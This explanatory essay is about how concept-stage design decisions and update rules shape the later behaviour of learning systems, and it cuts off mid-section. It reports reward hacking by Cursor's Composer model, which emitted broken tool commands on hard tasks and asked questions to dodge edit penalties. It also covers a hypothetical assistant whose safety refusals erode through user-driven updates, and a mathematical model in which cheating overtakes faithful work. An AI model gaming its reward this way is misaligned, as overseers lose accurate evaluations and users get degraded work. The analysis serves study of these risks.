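# How early design decisions shape the later behaviour of learning systems

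## What an early design decision is and why its effects are hard to foresee

A learning system is a system whose behaviour depends on data. Spam filters, film recommenders and chatbots are all examples, whether they learn before release, after release or both. Early design decisions are the choices designers make at the concept stage, before any working version exists, about a system's purpose, users, data and ways of learning. Years later the system may behave quite differently from what its designers intended, and it can be hard to tell how much of the difference comes from those decisions and how much from what happened afterwards.

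Drawing on earlier literature, *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues, 2026) notes that the framings and value commitments of the first ideas tend to persist through later development. It also notes that AI systems evolve as they accumulate data, so the link between an initial decision and the eventual behaviour changes over time. The study itself observed 18 designers working on a concept and did not follow any system into use.

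### A study assistant

Suppose a company plans an assistant that helps secondary-school students with their homework. A student types in a question, and the assistant replies with a hint, an explanation or a full solution. At the concept stage the company has no software, only a planning document with five decisions in it:

- Purpose: the assistant should help students learn to solve mathematics and science problems by themselves.
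- Data: it will learn from textbooks, worked solutions and transcripts of human tutors.
- Measure of success: the company will count the share of sessions in which the student marks the problem as solved.
- Memory: the assistant will keep a file on each student, with past mistakes and preferred explanations.
- Authority over later change: the company's engineers may retrain the assistant, teachers may switch features off, and students may delete their own files.

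The measure of success already fits the purpose badly, because a student who copies a full solution will mark the problem as solved just as readily as one who worked it out. Whether this mismatch affects behaviour depends on whether, and for how long, the company trains the assistant on the measure.

### The starting state and the update rule

A little notation makes that dependence easier to see. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), describe a learning system by an internal state $z$, which can include its numerical parameters, its stored memories and its earlier inputs and outputs. When the system receives an input $x$, it draws an output $y$ from a probability distribution that depends on both:

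$$y \sim p(y \mid z, x)$$

The environment then returns some feedback, such as a rating or a correction, and an update rule $U$ produces the next state:

$$z_{\text{next}} = U(z, x, y, \text{feedback})$$

In a frozen system, $U$ returns the old state unchanged, so the probability of each possible answer depends only on the question, not on who asks it or when.

Early decisions can affect the starting state, $z_0$, or the update rule, $U$. The starting state is everything the system carries into the period under study: parameters, stored data, instructions and existing tendencies. In the study assistant, the choice of textbooks and tutor transcripts affects $z_0$. The memory decision affects $U$ because it determines which parts of the state may change after release, and the decision about authority affects $U$ because it determines who may overwrite the state or replace the rule. The measure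 of success can affect either. It affects only $z_0$ if engineers use it only in training before release, but it affects behaviour at every update if they keep retraining the assistant on live sessions.

Writing out three interactions in a row shows why the distinction matters. Let $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ each stand for one question, its answer and the feedback:

$$z_3 = U(U(U(z_0, e_1), e_2), e_3)$$

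The starting state $z_0$ can remain the main influence over a long period if the rule makes only small changes, even though $z_0$ enters once and the rule enters at every step. The interactions also depend on $z_0$, because early answers affect what people ask next. An assistant that gives full solutions in its first month may attract students who want full solutions, and their approval then becomes the feedback for the second month. In this feedback loop, the system's outputs affect the data from which it later learns. The loop can produce path dependence, in which a later outcome depends on early events even when later conditions are the same.

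A system's trajectory is the sequence of states and behaviours it passes through. Two copies of the same assistant start from the same $z_0$ and follow the same $U$, but their trajectories can diverge as soon as they serve different students.

### Where a language model's starting state comes from

The company in the example would probably build on an existing large language model, a neural network trained on text. Such a network consists of many connected units, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start as random numbers, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and training gradually adjusts them until the network responds usefully.

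Training starts with pretraining on a very broad body of text. Midtraining continues with documents the developer has selected, and post-training then pushes the model towards desired behaviour. Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it receives a higher reward score. In one common version, the scores are based on people's judgements of the model's answers. For an ordinary chatbot, all of this happens before release, so a user's praise for an answer in a chat does not change the model's weights.

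"Early" is relative here because another firm produced most of the study assistant's starting state. That firm chose its own purpose, data and objectives before the company wrote its planning document. The company can add its textbooks during midtraining at the earliest, and it introduces its preference for hints over solutions during post-training or through written instructions.

### Four levels of learning after release

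Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems by what changes as they gain experience. Their scheme has a frozen level and three levels of learning, which designers can combine. It uses the term "context window" for the stretch of text that a language model can take into account at once.

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | Case from the study assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change | Each question gets an answer with no regard to the one before |
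| Learning within a session | The text in the context window | Until the session ends | A student mentions not having studied logarithms, and the assistant avoids them for the rest of the chat |
| Learning through stored memory | An external store, such as a file or database | Across sessions | A note that the student confuses mass with weight brings up a reminder a month later |
| Learning by changing weights | The model's own parameters | Across sessions, and for all users if they share one model | Ratings from thousands of sessions make full solutions more common |

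Learning within a session is standard in chatbots and in agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Learning through stored memory is also common. Chatbots keep notes on their users, and many business systems look up documents in a store that changes over time. The programming tool Cursor gained memory between sessions in its terminal application when it was renamed Grok Build in November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Grok Build, il nuovo nome di Cursor* (2026).

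Changing weights in response to use is rarer. According to *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, January 2026), it had not reached the leading general-purpose models at scale, and Pacchiardi and colleagues still classed it as a research topic in May 2026. One technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training tends to overwrite what a network has already learned.

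Narrower products have gone further. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrained its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from live use, converts users' responses into reward scores, adjusts all the model's weights, runs tests and releases the result. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Cursor model, which suggests code completions and learned from accepted and rejected suggestions at more than 400 million requests a day. By November 2026 a startup called Trajectory was selling automatic retraining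 as a service. According to Inc. Russia, its clients include Harvey and Rogo, which use the service for contract analysis and company valuation.

Composer is hard to classify under this scheme. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions released by a provider because they lack continuous and autonomous adaptation. Composer does change through new versions, each of which is tested. But these versions can appear several times a day and users' reactions drive them, so in practice $U$ acts on the weights all the time.

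It is also uncertain how far this fourth level will spread. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) argues that AI companies waste the data from everyday use, but it also presents the opposing argument that a model might learn a job without any change to its weights if its context window could hold six months of work experience.

### Drift, scaling and value shift

A system that learns nothing after release can still go wrong because the world around it changes. Data drift is a change in the inputs a system receives. If an examination board adds a statistics paper, students who used to ask about algebra start asking about sampling, and the assistant gets more questions of a kind it handles poorly. Concept drift, which is unrelated to the concept stage, is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. If the board starts requiring students to show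 their working, they ask the same questions as before, but a bare numerical answer no longer earns full marks.

Behavioural drift is a gradual internal change in what a system tends to do given the same input. In the notation above, $p(y \mid z, x)$ changes for a fixed $x$ because $z$ has changed. For example, the assistant gives a hint in response to a question in September but a full solution to the same question in March. A frozen system cannot drift in this way, but data drift and concept drift can still affect it.

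All three kinds of drift may show up as a rise in complaints, but the company can tell them apart by keeping some records. Asking the system the same questions each month shows behavioural drift, comparing this year's questions with last year's shows data drift, and marking old answers by the current scheme shows concept drift.

Scaling can mean growth in a model's size or training, as when the company swaps its model for a larger one that can complete whole examination papers. It can also mean growth in the number of people and tasks a system serves. If the assistant goes from three schools to three thousand, the model may stay the same while its effects change, because teachers begin to set homework on the assumption that every student has it. In *Exploring the Nuances of Designing (with/for) Artificial Intelligence*, Stoimenova and Price (2020) illustrate this kind of change with a project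 to detect Parkinson's disease from search-engine records. Predicting the disease from data has right and wrong answers. Once people use the test at home, its designers also have to settle how a person receives a diagnosis, what role doctors keep and who supports the family, and the parties disagree on those questions.

A value shift is a change either in what people value in a system or in the system's own goals. Parents who first wanted a homework assistant to help their children finish quickly may come to care more about whether the children can work unaided. The assistant may then no longer suit them, even if it behaves exactly as it did on the day of release. Alternatively, after much retraining on students' ratings, the assistant may come to favour pleasing students over correcting their mistakes.

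### Collingridge's dilemma

The general difficulty of steering a technology in time has a standard formulation, which comes from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge called it the dilemma of control. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, reconstructs the argument from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms. People must know that the technology has harmful effects or will have them, and they must be able to change it so as to avoid those effects. The argument then runs as follows:

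1. A technology is at either an early or a late stage of its development.
2. At the early stage change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the social consequences to say which change to make.
3. At the late stage the consequences are plain, but change has become expensive and slow.
4. Attempts at control therefore fail, either for lack of knowledge or because the technology has become too rigid.

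Collingridge's example is the car. In 1908 engineers could still have changed its design easily, but they could not foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today those effects are well known and the car is very hard to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that the second premise holds because a technology's effects appear only as people build it, use it on a large scale and adjust their habits to it. The third premise rests on what Collingridge called entrenchment. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many, and groups form with an interest in keeping things as they are.

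At the concept stage, the company can change the study assistant's measure of success from "problems marked as solved" to "marks in tests taken without help" by editing one line in a document. Five years later, the same change could be harder, because schools may have built timetables and coursework around the assistant, and the company may have used results on the old measure to sell it.

The first premise is the weakest. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, observe that Collingridge was not very specific about what counts as early or late. Croy argues that most technologies are somewhere between early and late, when people can predict some effects with some confidence. For example, an engineer in 1990 could foresee far more about the electric car than anyone in 1908 could about the petrol car.

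The second premise also has exceptions. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new technology may carry old, well-understood risks, such as the pollutants from burning fuel, and that industrial democracies have controlled many such risks. It finds control harder where harm depends on how people respond to an innovation, or where a technology's capabilities are broad and poorly defined. By that standard, the company could foresee a leak of student files and plan against it, but would have much more trouble foreseeing whether students gradually lose the habit of starting a problem alone.

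*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which applies the dilemma to AI, notes that Collingridge did not regard it as hopeless. He recommended making decisions that are easy to correct. The strict version of the dilemma is still better known. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2017) find that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma much more than they engage with his arguments.

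### What learning after release adds

Designers of a system that learns in use have to forecast both what society will do with it and how the system itself will change, and each forecast depends on the other. Designers of a 1908 car faced only the first problem, because the car's design was settled when it left the factory. Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that a learning system's outputs affect its next inputs, either because users react to them or because the system selects what to look at next. They think it plausible that small differences in state or input could then grow until long-range prediction fails, as in weather forecasting, even for someone who knows the update rule perfectly. How often this happens in practice is not yet known, and they want evaluators to study whole trajectories partly to find out.

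Learning after release also undermines Collingridge's third premise, that the effects are at least known by the late stage, because what people learn about a changing system can go out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant that refuses dangerous requests when evaluators test it. After release, users object to some refusals, and most of these users have legitimate reasons. If updates favour whatever satisfies users, refusals become rarer over thousands of conversations without anyone attacking the system, and the evaluators' report no longer describes it accurately. Developers now apply safety training last so that other training doesn't overwrite it, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that learning after release removes this advantage.

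The coding assistant is a thought experiment, but unplanned changes really happened twice with Cursor's Composer model. In the first case, Cursor's engineers initially discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool. The filter, which seemed like harmless data cleaning, meant that a broken command on a hard task could never earn a bad score, so the model learned to produce broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits the model made to users' code. Asking a clarifying question involved no edit and so carried no risk of a penalty. The model began asking questions instead of making risky edits, and its editing rate fell sharply. Both faults arose from small decisions about the update rule, and a test of the starting state alone would have been unlikely to reveal them.

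Learning after release can make late changes easier or harder. Jackson and colleagues report that the team noticed the falling edit rate through monitoring and repaired both faults by changing how it computed rewards. A company with a five-hour training cycle can come close to updating every copy of its product within a day, which a carmaker cannot do with cars already on the road. But the difficulty depends heavily on where the unwanted change is stored. An operator can delete a harmful document from a store, whereas the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that no reliable method exists for removing a harmful pattern from a model's weights. If the study assistant has filed a false note about a student, someone can erase it in seconds. But if thousands of ratings have taught it to hand out full solutions, the company would have to train the habit away or return to an older version,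 which would erase everything useful the assistant had learned since.

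## What designers can foresee at the concept stage

Cursor's engineers could notice Composer's falling edit rate because they had a working model and live users to watch. Designers at the concept stage have only interviews, sketches and mock-ups from which to judge how people will use a system and how that use will change it. Collingridge's dilemma implies that they know too little to make this judgement. Research on designers at work shows in more detail which effects they notice and which they miss.

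### A material that keeps changing

Designers often describe their work as a conversation with a material. The idea comes from Donald Schön, a theorist of professional practice, who used "backtalk" to mean the surprises that arise when a sketch or a lump of clay turns out differently from the plan. Two 2017 publications extended the idea to AI. Lars Erik Holmquist presented AI as a new design material in "Intelligence on tap", and Graham Dove and colleagues examined the difficulties of using machine learning as one. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues credit Holmquist with the point that this material keeps changing as people use it.

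A Spotify listener who replays some songs and skips others changes how the service behaves, and so continues the designer's work after the designer has left. Stoimenova and Price call this "design after design", a term from research on participatory design. They suggest that design firms charge a yearly or quarterly retainer instead of billing by the hour until handover. The proposal assumes that designers won't fully foresee a product's behaviour at the concept stage, and the retainer means the firm could audit the product at intervals and correct it.

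### Why some AI systems are harder to foresee than others

Software designers have always dealt with complicated technologies and unintended consequences, so it is fair to ask whether AI poses any new problem. In *Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design*, Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues (2020) drew on earlier research, their own design projects and their teaching experience to address this question. They trace the difficulties distinctive to AI to two sources.

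One source of difficulty is uncertainty about what the system will be able to do and how well it will do it. According to Yang and colleagues, this uncertainty is greatest when designers are still looking for ideas and falls once a working system exists. The company with the study assistant, for example, cannot tell from its planning document whether the model will be able to follow a student's half-finished proof. The other source is the complexity of the output. A navigation service, unlike a program that answers yes or no, might recommend more routes than a designer could draw.

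Yang and colleagues derive four levels of system from these two sources. A level 1 system, such as a face detector, learns from a self-contained dataset and produces a small, fixed set of outputs. They find that designers of these systems have no particular difficulty understanding what the technology can do, imagining uses for it, testing prototypes or working with engineers. A level 4 system, such as a search engine or a news feed, keeps learning after release and produces open-ended outputs, which makes all four activities hard. A simulator that follows hand-written rules works well as an early prototype up to level 2 but poorly from level 3 upwards.

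Designers can partly choose a product's level. A study assistant that remembers students, retrains on their ratings and writes free text belongs at level 4. If the company froze the model and let it mark answers only as right or wrong, the assistant would drop to level 1. Its behaviour would then be much easier to foresee, but the product would be far less useful.

A short list of possible outputs makes a system easy to sketch but doesn't help designers predict its inputs, so Level 1 may still be less safe than it sounds. *Designing AI systems* (Stoimenova, 2023), a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, describes how researchers deceived facial-recognition systems with a printed pattern on glasses or hats. It also describes how unusual online shopping during the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted companies' sales-forecasting models.

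### Eighteen designers and a twenty-minute task

Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues watched 18 designers try to think ahead. All had at least two years of professional experience, though only four had designed AI products professionally. In individual video calls, participants imagined an AI technology that would support designers three years in the future. Each picked one value from a list of ten, which included privacy, autonomy, sustainability and efficiency, then had 20 minutes to sketch a concept around it with the help of ChatGPT or similar tools. They thought aloud as they worked and then took part in a 45-minute interview.

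Sixteen of the 18 participants had trouble turning their value into anything concrete. One wanted to boost users' creativity but could not say what that meant for an interface. Another tried several times to explain creativity to ChatGPT, then realised that they meant only the ability to connect distant ideas.

Efficiency was the most popular choice, and the designers who chose it tended to settle on a concept quickly because the AI tools offered plenty of fitting suggestions. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues suspect that routine use of such tools had already narrowed what the designers could imagine. One participant gave a simpler explanation, citing rushed deadlines and poor allocation of resources at their own studio. The study had no comparison group working without AI, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

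In 13 of the 18 sessions, the researchers saw designers defer to the tool's apparent technical authority. Typically, the designer accepted and built on a suggestion that used familiar technical language and seemed to match the chosen value. One designer realized only later that they had let one AI define the possibilities for another and had hardly explored the alternatives. An AI tool can draw on a lot of information about existing techniques, but that information comes from existing systems, so its suggestions can carry old assumptions into a new concept without anyone choosing them. Some designers resisted by slowing down. One had accepted the first coherent answer, then deliberately questioned it and found problems they had missed.

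Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues distinguish this deference from the ordinary habit of accepting a good-enough solution under time pressure. The 20-minute task made that distinction hard to draw, because every participant was short of time.

The designers were more reliable at noticing that something was wrong than at saying what success would look like. One objected that the tool's ideas for giving users control created "the appearance of choice without real agency", but could not explain exactly what was wrong with them. A designer can recognise harm by reacting to a proposal already on the screen, but has to come up with a proposal to describe success.

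Anticipating a change in values is harder still, because designers must picture people who have lived with the system for some time and now want something different from it. Participants consistently struggled with this. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues give the example of a product built around ownership. Its designers might at first express ownership through customisation and control, but the way people use the product might later shift the meaning of ownership towards being able to see and correct what the system does. The study did not score the designers on either ability, so the contrast is based on the researchers' interpretation of sessions and interviews.

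The designers also missed some potential harms in their sketches. A concept for judging the sustainability of products would probably need constant data collection and retraining, but the sketch did not address the computing this would take. Another concept, centred on autonomy, automatically checked design work against an organisation's standards but showed no way to override the result. Working with a single value may have helped participants concentrate but made it harder to notice conflicts with other values. A second reader with a different value in mind could have found both problems on the day, without having to predict the future.

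### Trying out use before the system exists

To foresee how a system will behave, Stoimenova instead gives people a crude version of it and watches what they do with it. She does this because how a system behaves and how people use it affect each other, which she calls behaviour-use interdependence. This is a feedback loop like the study assistant's, and she tries to observe some of it at the concept stage.

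Her method runs through three steps and then starts again:

$$\text{purpose} + \text{data} \rightarrow \text{frame}$$

$$\text{frame} + \text{mode of action} + \text{intended actuation} \rightarrow \text{prototype}$$

$$\text{prototype} + \text{observed actuation} \rightarrow \text{outcomes}$$

The plus signs mean only that the designer considers the items together. A frame is a way of looking at the problem that already suggests a solution, usually in the form "if we do this, then that will follow". The mode of action is the system's behaviour, and actuation is what the user does with it.

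Stoimenova explains the steps with an imaginary developer whose purpose is to help people with chronic kidney disease feel in control of their health. The developer learns from interviews that doctors are often unsure about doses, because only a laboratory test can measure the potassium in a patient's blood. From this the developer forms a frame: if a device detects potassium regularly, doctors can adjust medication while the patient stays at home.

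In the second step the developer decides how the system should behave. A neural network will estimate potassium from the heart's electrical signals and alert the patient and the doctor when necessary. She also writes down how she intends patients to use the system, and builds a simple wristband. In the third step patients wear the wristband for a month with little guidance. They may feel more in control, as she hoped, but a patient and her partner may also start to obsess over insignificant changes in the readings. The developer would then include both effects in her data for the next round.

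Designers check the result of each step against a list of requirements and values, and the list grows as they learn. Stoimenova treats all three steps as kinds of abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it, or from a desired result to a design that might produce it. For the third step, the least familiar in design theory, she borrows the philosopher Magnani's term "manipulative abduction", roughly thinking by doing. For example, studying potassium would not teach the developer how a wristband affects a marriage.

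Keeping intended and observed use apart gives designers a record of their own mistakes. Wherever the two differ, the designers failed to foresee something.

### A fitness app that gave bad advice on purpose

Three master's students at Delft used the method from February to May 2020 to design an app for healthier eating and exercise. They interviewed five people about their habits and then built a mock-up with no working AI. For the first test they used the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a hidden person plays the part of the software. The project went through four rounds.

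The first prototype mostly followed people's stated preferences but occasionally suggested something they disliked. Participants felt in control of their routines but found the advice too impersonal. The students concluded that the app needed to learn preferences faster. Their idea was to have it make deliberate mistakes, so that users would correct it and reveal what they really liked.

The second prototype therefore gave advice that clashed with what participants had said about themselves, such as suggesting exercise at ten in the morning to someone who worked from nine to five. Some participants refused the advice, but others changed their minds to suit the app. One, who was "not a big fan of seafood", thought a suggested seafood dish looked good in the picture and agreed to try it.

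This worried the students, who did not want people to follow the app blindly. Their third prototype had subtler deviations, very hard workouts and elaborate recipes, and the students expected people to comply less readily. One participant was given a recipe that took eight hours to prepare and offered to cook it at the weekend. Another tried to work out what he could have said to make the app think he was a vegetarian. A man who saw a photograph of a female yoga instructor felt that the app was prejudiced against men who practise yoga.

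In the fourth round, the students made the app deliberately provocative. It introduced a personal AI trainer, blamed users for lack of commitment and displayed profile photos they had never uploaded. Some participants felt pressured, while others liked the new tone. Only two asked where the photos had come from, and one of them found it frightening. The students had also added pictures of male yoga instructors, and one participant now wondered why the app was showing him a man.

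Stoimenova counts 11 intended and unintended outcomes over the four rounds. The most useful is the compliance with bad advice, because it contradicted the assumption behind the design. The students had treated a user's reaction to bad advice as evidence of the user's true preferences, but for some participants the advice itself partly caused the reaction. An interview about eating habits probably wouldn't have revealed this, but a mock-up did.

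### Six prototypes of a charging assistant

In the second, larger project, Stoimenova worked with an unnamed multinational car maker from May to October 2021 on an in-car system for owners of electric cars. After a first phase of research, the team decided that the system's purpose was to help owners who cannot charge at home to "charge as they go", adding enough for the next trip whenever they stopped somewhere instead of waiting for a full battery. The team then sketched three concepts, chose a direction and tested six prototypes with two drivers who had just bought electric cars.

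| Prototype | What happened with the two drivers |
|---|---|
| 1. A computer voice asks drivers to film and explain how they charge, so that the car can learn | They felt anxious about costs, about finding a charger and about whether the system had understood them |
| 2. An app proposes a weekly charging plan, with things to do while the car charges | They found the plan hectic and midday charging disruptive, and they worried about privacy |
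| 3. The plan follows the driver's own calendar and adds photos of charging stations | One driver searched for 15 minutes and found the charger occupied; the other refused to share a calendar |
| 4. A dashboard shows how charging habits affect battery wear, money and waiting times | Both charged as they went more often, but some trips moved from bicycle to car |
| 5. The driver and the app build the plan together | Overnight charging continued, and trust in the app's price and walking estimates was low |
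| 6. A fuller dashboard asks the driver to set a monthly goal | They could not choose a goal and would not cut back on overnight charging |

The fourth prototype produced the most striking results. The driver who had refused to share a calendar one round earlier now gave the system unrestricted access to it. The team took this as a warning, though it would count as a success if measured by uptake, and added a new value to its list, that it should not be so easy to frighten people into handing over their data. The dashboard also prompted speculation about deliberately wearing out a battery to exploit the warranty. Driving instead of cycling in order to charge more often also defeats much of the point of charging efficiently.

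The effect did not last, either. In the fourth round, both drivers more often charged as they went, but by the sixth they were unwilling to give up charging overnight. A team that had stopped after the fourth prototype would have made a much more optimistic forecast.

By the end the team had begun to doubt the original purpose. Drivers were happy to leave their cars plugged in at public chargers long after the batteries were full, which kept other people from charging. Stoimenova wrote a new purpose, to stop owners from occupying chargers they are not using. Such a change takes little work at the concept stage. Flickr, another of her examples, had to make a comparable change after launch, when the photo-sharing tool in an online game proved more popular than the game.

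### What the mock-ups leave out

Stoimenova taught the students, led the car project and coded its data herself, so someone else needs to repeat the work before anyone can say how much of the success is due to the method. She presents it as theory-building and leaves its main prediction, that the method will help designers of most kinds of AI system, for later research to test. Both accounts end with a concept, and the sessions that Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues ran ended after 70 minutes. None of these studies followed a concept into years of use, so they cannot show how often a forecast made at this stage comes true. They are good evidence of how designers reason, and the two Delft projects add some evidence of how a few people respond in the first weeks or months.

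Foreseeing a problem does not always prevent it. In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams and used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had predicted. The algorithm lowered many grades, and pupils at state schools fared worse on average than those at private schools. The government then abandoned it. Stoimenova notes that the Royal Statistical Society had warned of potential problems months earlier. These problems were easier to foresee than those of a learning system, because the algorithm applied a fixed procedure to one year's pupils and did not adapt to its users.

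The largest omission is the update rule. In both of Stoimenova's projects, people changed the prototype between rounds after discussing what had gone wrong. The mock-ups therefore tested how a system's behaviour affects use, but not the other half of the interdependence she describes, in which use changes the system's behaviour without a designer stepping in. When the participant agreed to try the seafood, the students saw a problem and redesigned the app. An app that retrained itself on accepted suggestions would have recorded a liking for seafood and offered more of it.

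A mock-up could reveal some of this behaviour if its designers wrote down the update rule first and then followed it. For the study assistant, a human tutor could play the software for two weeks, with instructions to give a slightly fuller answer each time a student marks a problem as solved. If the tutor was giving complete solutions by the second Friday, the company would have learned, before writing any code, that its measure of success can push the software towards doing students' work for them. It still would not know whether a real model would change in the same way after thousands of small updates from thousands of students, or how long the tutor transcripts in its training data would delay that change.

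## Mathematical models of when starting conditions last

A human tutor who plays the study assistant for two weeks can apply an update rule a few dozen times. A mathematical model can run a rule for thousands of steps from any starting state with little effort, but it leaves out nearly everything else about the system. How long the starting state matters varies even among very simple models. In some, two copies that start slightly apart stay apart forever, while in others they end up in the same state wherever they started.

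### Early luck in an urn

The standard example of path dependence is an urn of red and blue balls that the mathematician George Pólya studied in the 1920s. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another ball of the same colour, then repeats this many times.

If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the first draw moves the share of red balls from a half to either two-thirds or one-third. The hundredth draw moves it by less than one percentage point, because by then the urn holds more than a hundred balls. The share therefore settles towards a value that the early draws largely determine. If many people ran the experiment, their long-run shares of red would be spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

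Nothing pulls an urn back after a lucky run. If it holds $n$ balls and a share $p$ of them are red, the expected share after the next draw is still $p$:

$$p \cdot \frac{pn+1}{n+1} + (1-p) \cdot \frac{pn}{n+1} = p$$

An urn that starts with more balls tends to stay closer to its initial proportions. One that starts with 100 of each colour ends up between 43% and 57% red in about 95 runs out of 100. If the balls stand for records in a dataset, a large initial dataset protects the system from early accidents but also makes the initial proportions harder to change.

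In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues used the urn to model software such as PredPol, which uses past records to forecast where crime will happen. The two colours stand for neighbourhoods A and B. Each day the police draw a ball to decide where to send an officer, and they add a ball of that colour if the officer discovers a crime there. The model assumes that the police send patrols in proportion to past counts, that the software stores only those counts, and that an officer who visits a neighbourhood discovers crime at its true rate. The last assumption is generous to the police because it rules out bias in what officers notice.

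If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, this model is Pólya's urn, except that on some days the urn does not change. Suppose the historical records contain 80 crimes from A and 20 from B, perhaps because officers used to patrol A more. The expected share of patrols in A then stays at 80%, however much new data is collected.

With unequal rates the long-run result is more extreme. Let $x$ be the share of balls for A, and let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be the chances that a visit turns up a crime. The police add a ball for A with probability $x\lambda_A$ and a ball for B with probability $(1-x)\lambda_B$, so the average change in $x$ is proportional to

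$$x(1-x)(\lambda_A - \lambda_B)$$

This is positive whenever A has more crime, however small the difference, so in the end nearly all patrols go to A. The starting mix of balls does not affect that limit, but approaching it can take a very long time. Suppose the urn begins with 100 balls of each colour. If officers find crime on 20% of visits to A and 10% of visits to B, B's share falls to a tenth by the time the urn holds about 9,000 balls. If the rates are 11% and 10%, the same fall takes roughly three trillion balls, so for any real police force the starting records determine where patrols go.

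Residents' crime reports enter the data regardless of where officers patrol, and Ensign and colleagues found that these reports weaken the runaway effect without removing it. They also proposed a repair that keeps the old records and changes only the rule for adding new ones. After discovering a crime, the police draw a second ball and add the new record only if the two colours differ. The chance of adding a record is then $x(1-x)\lambda_A$ for A and $x(1-x)\lambda_B$ for B. The patrol shares cancel out of the ratio between these chances, so the urn approaches the true ratio of the crime rates from any start.

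### Reinforcement learning with a fixed list of answers

In Pólya's urn, an early lead lasts on average but does not grow. A common form of reinforcement learning can make an early lead grow, even between two equally good answers.

Suppose a system has a fixed list of possible answers to one question. Each answer $i$ has a score $\theta_i$, and the system picks it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

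This function, the softmax, turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Language models use it to choose each token. If answer $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, the average reward is $\bar r = \sum_i p_i r_i$. Policy-gradient training changes the scores in the direction that raises $\bar r$ fastest, so it needs to know how $\bar r$ responds to each score. Raising $\theta_i$ makes answer $i$ more likely and takes probability away from every other answer $j$:

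$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i(1-p_i), \qquad \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial \theta_i} = -p_i p_j$$

Multiplying each change by the matching reward and adding them up gives

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i r_i - p_i \sum_j p_j r_j = p_i (r_i - \bar r)$$

Each training step adds this amount, times a learning rate, to the answer's score. The score therefore rises when the answer does better than average, and it rises more if the system already gives that answer often.

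Take a learning rate of 1 and three answers, two of them good and one worthless. The average reward at the start is 0.5.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Change in score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First good answer | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.15 | 0.36 |
| Second good answer | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.10 | 0.23 |
| Worthless answer | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.41 |

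Both good answers have become more common, but the ratio of the first to the second has risen from 1.5 to about 1.58. After ten steps the probabilities are about 65%, 28% and 8%, and the ratio is 2.3. The second answer's probability has begun to fall by then, even though the answer has earned full marks every time.

Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's condition before reinforcement learning affects its later alignment, uses this model to describe what it calls "rich-get-richer" dynamics. If the steps are very small, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two equally good answers grows at the rate $(p_1 - p_2)(r - \bar r)$. The first factor is positive as long as answer 1 leads, and the second is positive as long as a worse answer has any probability left, so the lead never shrinks. The growth slows as the worse answer disappears, because the average reward approaches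 the reward of the good answers. Geodesic credits the first proof to Barzdukas and colleagues (2026).

The result depends on the factor $p_i$ in the update. The natural policy gradient omits this factor and changes each score by $r_i - \bar r$. In the example, both good answers' scores would rise by 0.5, so the ratio of their probabilities would stay at 1.5. The starting preference would last under either rule, but only the ordinary policy gradient would amplify it.

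### Why a good start delays cheating

A system may also find two ways to succeed that earn different rewards. Geodesic considers a model that can complete 80% of its tasks faithfully but can also use a trick that always earns full reward without doing the work. Faithful attempts therefore earn 0.8 on average, cheating earns 1 and failing earns 0. In the study assistant, students might mark the problem as solved in 80% of sessions when given a hint, but every time when given a complete solution.

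Suppose the model starts with a 19% chance of a faithful attempt, a 1% chance of cheating and an 80% chance of failing. The average reward is 0.162. The faithful score rises by $0.19 \times 0.638$, or about 0.12, and the cheating score by $0.01 \times 0.838$, or about 0.008. Cheating gets a higher reward, but the model cheats so rarely that the faithful score rises about fifteen times as much.

This advantage lasts only while there are failures to replace. Once the model stops failing, it divides its attempts between faithful work and cheating. If it cheats with probability $h$, the average reward is $0.8 + 0.2h$. Faithful work now earns slightly less than the average, so its score falls, while the score for cheating rises. This happens for any positive $h$, and a softmax gives every answer a positive probability, so under the exact gradient cheating always takes over in the end.

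The delay can still be long, because the gap between the two scores closes by $0.4h(1-h)$ at each step, which is small when $h$ is small. The table gives the approximate number of steps before the model cheats half the time, assuming a learning rate of 1 and no failures left at the start.

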